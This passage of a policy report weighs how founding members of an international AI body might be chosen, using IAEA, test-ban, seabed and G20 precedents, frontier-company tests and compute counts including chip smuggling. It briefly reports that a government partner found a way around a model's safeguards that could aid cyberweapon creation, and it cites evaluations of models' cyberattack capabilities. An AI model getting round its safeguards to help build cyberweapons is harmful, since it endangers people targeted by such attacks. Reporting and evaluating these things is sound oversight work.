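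Belgium argued that the producers, "without whom there would be no Agency", had a right to their seats. Burma warned of a "monopoly" and Denmark of a new division into unequal groups. Egypt wanted any state claiming nuclear superiority to prove it. India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation for the atomic age. The Philippines proposed abolishing the supplier seats but didn't press for a vote, to avoid delaying the agency.

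A state could not hold a producer's seat two years in a row, so the four producers had to take turns. The technology seats had no such limit, and because the outgoing Board filled them each year, the same countries kept returning. By 1969 the United States was describing the Board as having "11 de facto permanent members". Four years later an amendment abolished the supplier category and enlarged the technology one, and neither Belgium nor Portugal sat on the next Board.

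Belgium's case also shows how a list of named states can become outdated. Its uranium came mostly from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but the Statute continued to list Belgium as a producer until 1973. In the terms used for AI chips, Belgium was the mining company's headquarters state and the Congo was the host. Niger complained in 1977 that it would be absurd if the regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. Kazakhstan, which became the world's largest producer, could not stand for an elected seat for about three decades because no regional group would admit it. The Far East group did so in 2025.

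### How far the chip parallel goes

The Netherlands could make almost the same argument today about its lithography machines that Belgium made about uranium. Both are small states that control something larger powers need for a technology those powers lead. The history suggests that such a state can win a seat while the founders are still drafting the treaty, but can lose it once they need its supply less.

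The parallel is weaker on how long buyers need the supplier. Uranium occurs in many countries, and prospectors found much more of it once governments were paying, but new sources of EUV machines can't be found by prospecting. Buyers can also stockpile uranium in case a supplier refuses to sell, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years. Both differences suggest that chip suppliers would have a stronger and longer-lasting claim than Belgium had.

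An AI body would also do a different job from the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 partly to reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, and members were to supply it with material for peaceful use. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and by 1957 none of them was likely to happen soon. The Statute allowed members to offer uranium but did not require it. The producers therefore held seats in return for supplying a fuel bank that handled very little material. An AI body would need chip suppliers for nearly the opposite reason, to track their sales and refuse some customers. Their claim to seats would last as long as the body controlled chips. If it stopped controlling them, a seat reserved for the Netherlands would look as odd as Belgium's did by the late 1960s.

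### Why the seats became so hard to change

The IAEA tried to measure which states were "most advanced." In 1988 a working group tested six ways of sharing out seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contribution. It concluded that the test showed the "futility" of relying on any single factor. A group that began work in 1995 won fair support for a set of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them, the same problem the ILO had faced seventy years before.

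Even without a formula, the Board could admit an obvious newcomer quickly. When China joined in 1984, governments agreed to an extra reserved seat "unanimously and even without any discussion", as Mayhew records. China took the seat that year, six years before the amendment came into force. Adding seats for other states has been far slower. An amendment approved in 1999 to enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats is still not in force. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, and by 2025 it had 68 of the necessary 120 acceptances. The number required rises as the agency gains members, and was 96 in 2007.

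This is discouraging for a founding coalition that expects to correct its membership later. The states that already had seats had little reason to admit others quickly. China was admitted quickly, but that is weak evidence that a less powerful latecomer would be.

### Forty-four names, each with a veto

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after all 44 "States listed in Annex 2" ratify it. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty, and the annex lists every state that was a member of the Conference on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in an IAEA table of countries with power reactors or in another of countries with research reactors.

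The drafters used reactors as a stand-in for the ability to make a bomb. This let them include India, Pakistan and Israel without formally calling them nuclear powers. Britain, China and Russia wanted the treaty to bind all three. The reactor criterion also gave Bangladesh and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which each had a research reactor, the same power over the treaty's future as the United States.

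India strongly objected to making the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty depend on its signature, and blocked agreement in the Conference on Disarmament. Other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but the treaty still could not enter into force until all 44 states listed in Annex 2 ratified it. By the end of 2023, nine of them were preventing this: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

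The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list of required states was reasonable, since a test ban without India or the United States would leave major nuclear powers free to test. But requiring every listed state to ratify let any one of them block the treaty's entry into force. The IAEA Statute was more flexible. It required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the agency needed several leading states to start but no single one could block it.

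### Separate seats for separate interests

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A 1994 agreement divides the 36 seats on its Council into groups, which avoids having to rank different kinds of importance. Four seats are for states that account for more than 2% of world consumption or imports, by value, of the minerals found there. Four are for states among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining, and four are for major exporters that mine the same minerals on land. Another six represent developing countries with special interests, such as island or landlocked states, and the last 18 are filled so that the Council as a whole is balanced by region.

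The exporting states on the Council stand to lose if seabed mining succeeds, and the agreement protects them through its voting rules. When the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs the support of two-thirds of its members and fails if a majority in any of the main groups opposes it. Blocking a measure through the exporters' group therefore takes three of its four members.

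This is the most promising model for a technology whose buyers, developers and suppliers are different states, although it has drawbacks. States can qualify for more than one group and must bargain over which one to sit in. The agreement also reserves a place among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy when the underlying convention took effect in 1994. That state is the United States, which has never joined. By the end of 2025, the Council had also spent more than a decade on rules for commercial mining without finishing them. The groups' power to block decisions may have contributed to the delay, but members also disagree about whether anyone should mine the seabed at all.

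### Choosing without a rule

The G20 began in 1999 as a forum for finance ministers and central bankers after the Asian financial crisis. The finance ministers of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, invited "systemically significant" countries but published no threshold for the term. Paul Martin, then Canada's finance minister, later recalled sketching a list of members on a brown envelope with Larry Summers, the US Treasury secretary. They wanted large economies and some regional balance. The founding members were 19 countries and the European Union. Spain is not a member, although its economy is bigger than those of several members, but it has a standing invitation as a guest.

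Choosing the G20's members by discretion was quick, and the group already existed when leaders needed one in the 2008 financial crisis. Discretion also let members add the African Union in 2023 without amending a treaty. But a member with no written right to its seat has little basis for challenging its exclusion. In November 2025, President Trump announced that the United States, as host for 2026, would not invite South Africa, a founding member.

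### Gains and risks of each type

| Type of rule | Example | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated achievement | NPT: a nuclear explosion before 1967 | Certainty, and no reward for racing to qualify | No way to recognise a later power such as India |
| Ranked importance | ILO: states of chief industrial importance | Membership can follow changes in the world | Choosing indicators and weights to suit particular states |
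| Technology and supply | IAEA: most advanced members and uranium producers | Brings in expertise and needed inputs | Leaders renew their own seats, while suppliers lose theirs when demand changes |
| Fixed list | Test-ban treaty: 44 states with reactors | Everyone knows whose consent matters | One refusal can stop the treaty if every name must ratify |
| Separate categories | Seabed Authority: consumers, investors, exporters | No need to rank different kinds of importance | Overlapping claims, a large council and slow decisions |
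| Discretion | G20: "systemically significant" economies | Speed, and easy additions | Arbitrary omissions and no secure right to a seat |

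## Does having a frontier AI company make a state an AI power?

The IAEA reserved seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. An equivalent rule for AI would reserve seats for states with a frontier AI company, clearly including the United States and probably China. Britain is harder to classify because its best-known AI company, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American firm. France and Canada have independent developers, Mistral and Cohere, but on current evidence neither company is close enough to the frontier for its country to qualify.

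The argument for the rule goes like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of frontier AI companies.
2. A state can control what the companies in its jurisdiction train and release.
3. A coalition that wants to limit dangerous capabilities therefore needs the states that have those companies.

The conclusion also depends on each state having some control that the other founders lack. If the United States can already stop a company from releasing a model, adding the United Kingdom may contribute very little. The argument leaves open whether the coalition needs other states for different reasons, such as their chip factories.

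### Do dangerous capabilities appear there first?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models could run any code they liked on the target, the most serious result, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never achieved this. In the other, a simulated attack on a company network, the strongest American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

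A few American companies did reach a dangerous capability first, but their lead was short. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models managed six and seven. In UK AISI's other cyber tests, quoted in Import AI (2026), two earlier Chinese models matched frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Controlling the frontier companies therefore gives a coalition some warning, but well under a year.

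### Counting models by country

Stanford HAI counted five notable models from South Korea in 2025 and one each from Britain, France and Canada, far fewer than from the United States or China. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, and a model can qualify through citations or historical significance as well as performance. So South Korea's five, four of them from LG AI Research, are not necessarily near the frontier.

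The British figure depends heavily on the counting method. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author of its paper has an institutional affiliation, so a joint model can count more than once. Google produced twelve notable models that year, including DeepMind's, but Britain's total was one, so most of the twelve must have counted as American only.

In a separate index of model capabilities that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, compared with 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On that labelling, Britain shared credit for a model at the top of the index. But in its summary of the same data, Epoch AI credits every frontier model since 2023 to the United States, and in May 2026 it listed a newer Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as only American.

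Measuring training compute doesn't settle the question. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of each year's notable models and divides a multinational model equally among its countries, so an Anglo-American model counts half for each. With data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. However, Poleg has to leave out models without a compute estimate, and Epoch AI's capability table has none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro, so the equal split is probably never applied to the models that matter most to Britain's share.

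If a treaty relied on such data, Britain's status as an AI power would depend on which country the compilers recorded for each entry. The ILO had the same problem with its seven indicators.

### How near is "near the frontier"?

A company can qualify with models that are only near the frontier, so the rule needs a limit on how far behind they may be. Estimates of China's lag vary a good deal. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, but that Kimi K3 had since beaten two leading American models in one set of coding tests.

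박 (2026) reports in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that by October a later version had come fourth on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A month later, Ahmed (2026) expected the gap to grow, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed's reasons included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

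| Measurement | Period | Chinese models' distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI's cyber tests (Import AI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (박) | October 2026 | 3 points |
| Forecast (Ahmed) | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

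China would qualify on only some of these figures with a six-month cutoff, but on every estimate for 2026 that uses months with a twelve-month cutoff. Twelve months seems safer, since leaving China out would defeat the purpose of a limit on training.

Percentage gaps are harder to use because their meaning depends on the scale. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gave the gap as 2.7% in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave it as about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or about 9% of a leading model's score. At that rate, a 3% gap on the index would equal about four months of progress.

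France's Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147. At the same rate, that 12-point gap puts France roughly ten months behind, with a wide margin of error. That would fall just within a twelve-month limit, but the result is old, and later rankings look worse for France. None of the fifty top-ranked models in *Sovereign by necessity?* came from France, Canada, South Korea or the Gulf states.

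A lag also shows how far behind a company is while the leaders keep moving, not how fast it would catch up if they stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capability from what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If American companies slowed down, there would be less new American capability to copy, so an eight-month lag doesn't mean that China would catch up eight months into an American pause.

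### Which state does a company belong to?

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, an American research group, in 2023. The combined company has its headquarters in London, research staff in both countries and an American owner. It runs on Google's chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute.

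DeepMind is British by headquarters, American by ownership and chips, and both by staff. The location of the chips is probably the weakest of these four tests, since many developers rent theirs. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, and this did not change whose company Anthropic was.

The main test for a founding coalition is whether a state's government can legally stop the company from offering a model, and how widely its order would take effect. A coalition admits a state so that the state will enforce the rules, and the other tests matter mainly as evidence of whether it can.

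Mistral and Cohere are simpler cases. Mistral is headquartered in Paris and has no parent company. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, with a stake of about 11%, but this gives the Dutch government no power over Mistral's models. Cohere is headquartered in Toronto. In 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power in a Canadian data centre that an American company, CoreWeave, would run.

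| | Google DeepMind | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | London | Paris | Toronto |
| Owner | Alphabet, Google's American parent | No parent company | No parent company |
| Near the frontier? | Yes | About ten months behind in 2025 | No model in the 2026 top fifty |
| Government best placed to stop a worldwide release | United States | France | Canada |

France and Canada have more control over their leading developers than Britain has over DeepMind, but those developers are less important than DeepMind. The United States can also put pressure on both companies because they depend on American-designed chips. It could hinder the training of Mistral's next model much more easily than it could make Mistral withdraw a finished one.

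If the leading AI companies accepted limits, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada would matter more, because either could eventually take the lead if it kept advancing without them. A coalition would therefore want France and Canada to sign early, but that alone would not give them a right to help write the rules.

### The order to Anthropic

One example of this kind of power is the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

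The dispute was about Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted government partner had found a way around them that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the discovery narrow and said it exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

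The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. It has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also had to treat use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and gets an answer without receiving the model, and American export rules have traditionally treated such access as a service outside their scope. At least one company sued on 23 June. Miller (2026)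 reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls a week later after a review.

By then the order had already worked, because Anthropic obeyed it before any court ruled. This suggests that effective jurisdiction depends less on a clear statute than on having the company within the state's reach. Competitors also took notice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. Yet a presidential order earlier in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

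This power may weaken with use. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. CEPA reported anger in Europe and gains for Chinese competitors. If customers move to models from elsewhere, a later American order will affect fewer of them.

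### Could Britain do the same to DeepMind?

Britain could do part of this. Its Export Control Act of 2002 covers transfers of technology as well as goods, and ministers can already tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an item they suspect will be used for weapons. They could try to apply these powers to DeepMind's London office. But Britain has no statute written for frontier models, and a British court might well have the same doubts about whether using a model counts as an export.

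Even a lawful British order might not remove a model worldwide, because Google owns the chips and could keep running a finished model from American data centres with American staff. Losing the London researchers would delay its next model, and Google might comply to protect its British business. This gives Britain bargaining power, but much less control than the US Commerce Department exercised over Anthropic in one evening.

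The US government has more control over DeepMind than the British government does. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the June order against Anthropic as a possible precedent for Google, and the Center for American Progress lists DeepMind among the American frontier labs. Because the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, a similar letter to Google could bar many of DeepMind's London researchers from using models they had built.

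Britain adds little control over DeepMind to a coalition that includes the United States. In a coalition without the United States, such as a treaty among middle powers, Britain would be the only member with any direct control over a frontier AI company, so its membership would be nearly essential.

### Models that anyone can download

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model or alter it. This is the most serious objection to the company test, because no government can order the withdrawal of a model that thousands of people have copied. The developer loses control too, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

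American law is of little help here. Export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed, and *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 when Moonshot AI was about to publish it, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A coalition that controlled only American companies might therefore delay a dangerous capability by just a few months.

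But the objection makes the developer's home state more important, because its government can act before publication, while the weights are still on the company's own machines. Nobody can recall them afterwards. That strengthens the case for including China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Outsiders could not easily bargain with dozens of companies, but Beijing has jurisdiction over all of them.

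Cheaper training lets new developers in states outside the coalition reach a given capability, and no single government can prevent this. Having a frontier AI company therefore becomes a weaker test of whether a state is an AI power, so a list of founders based on today's companies would need regular review.

### Should state expertise count?

Britain also has a claim that doesn't depend on DeepMind. A limit on dangerous capabilities requires someone who can measure them, and UK AISI is one of the few government bodies that has measured them in models from several countries. The IAEA's first Board set a precedent for rewarding this kind of contribution when it reserved a seat for a supplier of technical assistance.

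Under the definition of an AI power, however, the question is whether the other founders could manage without British evaluators. They probably could, though with some loss. CAISI does similar work and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without British help. Britain might be harder to replace in an agreement between the United States and China, because Beijing is unlikely to accept measurements made only by American officials. As a close American ally, Britain is hardly neutral, but a second set of results would still make it harder for either side to misreport a test.

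This expertise also depends on access to closed models. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders cannot do without the developers' cooperation. The Trump administration has since completed a framework for releasing frontier models but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI would have to work mainly with open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones, and Britain would find it much harder to argue that a coalition needs its evaluators.

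## How would a state's computing power be counted?

Counting chips requires deciding which state each chip belongs to, though it avoids the judgments about model quality needed to count frontier companies. A chip could be assigned to the state where it is located, the home state of the company that owns it, or any state that can lawfully switch it off or forbid its use. The United States ranks first under all three methods, but how far behind China is and the results for nearly every other state vary with the method.

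The counting methods give different results for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those chips count for Malaysia and its neighbours by location, for Singapore by ownership, and at least partly for the United States by legal control, because US export rules determine whether Megaspeed can buy more. None of these methods counts the chips for China, although Chinese companies used them, unless some of the chips went there. American officials suspect that some did, which Megaspeed denies.

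### Where the chips stand

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the best count by location. In October 2026 it put 72% of all AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI combined worldwide customs records with data on domestic production, so the Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

All other states share the remaining 18%, and which of them ranks third is much less certain. As a rough guide, the six G7 members other than the United States averaged just under 1% each in the supercomputer data that Abecassis and colleagues used. That average doesn't account for any computing power outside the G7 and China.

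Customs records cover chips regardless of who owns them, which is their main advantage. But chips often cross borders inside other goods, and customs officers then record only those goods. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that the United States would have to import around 15% of global production to use about a quarter of the world's chips, yet it reports importing only 3% of the world total. A count of AI chips therefore has to include servers, but the customs category for servers also covers machines without AI chips.

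A record of a chip crossing a border also doesn't show whether the chip stayed or was put to use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while United Nations trade data lists it separately. Whether the coalition counts these chips as China's depends on which convention it follows and whether it includes chips in storage.

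### Who owns them

Epoch AI counts computing power by ownership. It starts with sales of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then assigns the chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total American share is higher because other American companies, such as xAI and CoreWeave, also own chips.

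Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Google, an American company, alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, which was roughly a quarter of the world's total and four to five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

These shares are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes ownership informally, and outside investors may own part of a data centre that it assigns to a technology company. It counts a chip as owned once the chipmaker records the sale, which can be when a server assembler receives the chip, weeks or months before it runs in a data centre. A significant minority of chips also belong to owners that Epoch AI doesn't identify, so this list doesn't establish which state ranks third either.

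A more serious problem with counting chips by ownership is that the owner's home government may not control them. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and this method credits all of those chips to the United States, even though the host government could send police to the site. Liu and Turobov (2026) found in *AI supply chain country report* that ownership and location also differ across the wider supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither headquarters nor territory alone establishes government control.

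### Who can switch them off

A host government can cut the power to a data centre or seal the building, whoever owns the chips. The owner's home government can order the company to stop, as the United States did to Anthropic. A government that hosts neither the building nor the company may still have some control if it licenses the hardware.

The United States greatly extended this last kind of control on 19 November 2026 with a new rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), anyone in the world who supplies advanced AI chips now needs an American licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other states under an American arms embargo.

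"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance above 12,000,000. An H100 scores 15,824 on that scale, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is a small data centre by current standards. The limit applies across data centres linked to work as one. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator who bought chips to serve local customers can't switch to serving Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in America.

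The effects came quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

However, refusing to supply chips is different from switching them off. The rule applies when hardware changes hands or use. Operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so the main threat to them is losing access to the next generation of chips. A host government could shut down their existing chips the same day.

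The United States' share of computing power depends on which kinds of control count. It has full territorial authority over the 72% within its borders. If licensing also counts, its share would be close to 90%, because American companies design most of the chips, which gives it some control over most of the 18% outside both the United States and China. But Malaysia can still switch off a data centre in Malaysia, so the same chip can count for two states, and the shares then add up to more than 100%.

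| Method | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% together |
| Ownership | More than 71% | Just over 5% | Part of an unidentified remainder |
| Lawful control | 72%, or close to 90% with licensing power | Chips on its own territory | Chips they host, often subject to American licensing |

Lawful control is closest to what a founding coalition needs to count, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Location is probably the best substitute, because inspectors must visit the chips where they are and only the host government can let them in.

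### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the missing amount through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be wrong, then scaled it up on the assumption that the authorities and journalists had probably detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by their likely sales and got 700,000. It then averaged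 simulated results from the two models to get its final estimate.

The detection rate matters most and is little more than a guess. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and took its central value partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The broadly similar totals in two earlier studies add less support than they seem to, because Epoch AI based its model of sellers on one of the studies and the other built on the same work.

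The newest outside figure is higher, partly because it runs through most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of cooling and other overheads, so 1.5 gigawatts would power one to two million H100s.

Smuggling also explains most of the gap between China's share by ownership and by location. Chinese companies bought 5% openly or got it from Huawei, and adding the 3% that was smuggled gives 8%, close to the 10% in the customs-based estimate. Using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range would put China's share between about 7% and 13%.

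### Re-exports and rented chips

Much of the smuggling seems to pass through Southeast Asia. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China, and found that some were transshipped through the region.

Malaysia is the best-documented case. It imported $6.45 billion of AI processors from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). A count based on those imports would make Malaysia look like a fast-rising AI power. But Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the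 prices in the largest American smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Some gaps between customs records have innocent explanations. China generally records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia can appear as Taiwanese in Chinese records and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwanese ones. Nanos and colleagues point this out but still think many of the servers contained AI chips. Shipments recorded from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per machine, far more than an ordinary server costs.

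They also believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. If so, a count of American chip imports is too high unless it subtracts re-exports.

Renting causes a different error, because the chips never move. Before the November rule, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad legally if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was Chinese. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

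Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad should probably not count towards China's claim to a seat, because Beijing cannot keep them running if the host state or the United States objects, and it cannot give inspectors access to them. They still affect what those developers could train, so an agency would want a separate record of who uses large clusters.

### The Emirates' 23 million

A ranking published in 2025 is a good warning about national compute tables. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gave these totals:

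| State | H100-equivalents in the ranking |
|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million |
| China | 400,000 |

The Emirati figure alone is larger than the world's stock at the time. Stanford HAI put that stock at 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's figures for Google imply it was about 20 million. The figures for the ten states in the ranking add up to more than 79 million.

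The most likely explanation is that TRG Datacenters added planned sites to working ones. It took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, the subject of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset includes projects that developers have only announced. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI's cluster data, charted systems up to July 2025 separately from planned expansion through 2030. TRG Datacenters published a single total for each state and presented it as computing power in 2025.

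Readers could have spotted the mistake from the ranking's other numbers. It listed 188,000 chips for the Emirates, which would make each chip equal to 123 H100s. Nvidia's B200, among the best chips of 2025, equals about two and a half. The ranking also gave the Emirates 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity, or 277 watts for each H100-equivalent. A real H100 needs about five times that, including the data centre's overheads.

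China, by contrast, is ranked too low because it discloses so little. The ranking listed 230 Chinese clusters, the most of any country, but put China seventh, behind India. For the same reason, the Federal Reserve treated the figure for existing Chinese systems as a lower bound and left Chinese projects out of its chart of planned sites. Adding announcements to a count therefore favours states that publicise their plans over those that keep them secret.

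*Compute Power by Geography*, from the small data-graphics site Visuals for Humans, used a later version of the same dataset but kept only the 482 clusters with confirmed locations and performance. The United States had 77.6% of the computing power in those clusters and China had 10.8%, leaving under 12% for everyone else. The Emirates no longer ranked second. The site isn't a strong authority, but its result is close to Epoch AI's estimate from customs records. A coalition that allocated seats by the TRG ranking would have placed six states ahead of China, including France and India.

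### Where to put the threshold

A threshold could be a share of the world's compute, an absolute stock or the size of a state's largest site.

With a threshold of a 10% share, the United States would qualify, while China would be right at the threshold if computing power is counted by location and well below it if counted by ownership. With a 5% threshold, China would qualify easily by location and barely by ownership. Probably no other state would qualify, though one could conceivably hold a third of the remaining 18%, which would be enough. A 5% threshold would therefore probably produce the same two founders that Scher and colleagues named without using a formula.

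A 1% threshold makes the results arbitrary, because the other G7 members average close to that figure and small errors would decide which of them got in. One percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed late that year, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips, which Epoch AI counts as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Whether one company's missing chips were counted could therefore decide whether the state hosting them met the threshold.

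An absolute stock is easier to write into a treaty, although any fixed number becomes easier to reach as the world's total grows. Suppose the threshold had been 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had acquired about 1.2 million through open purchases and its own production, and about 2 million including smuggled chips, so it would have qualified only because of the smuggled chips. American negotiators would resent that, but a limit on training has to cover smuggled chips because they train models as well as legal ones do.

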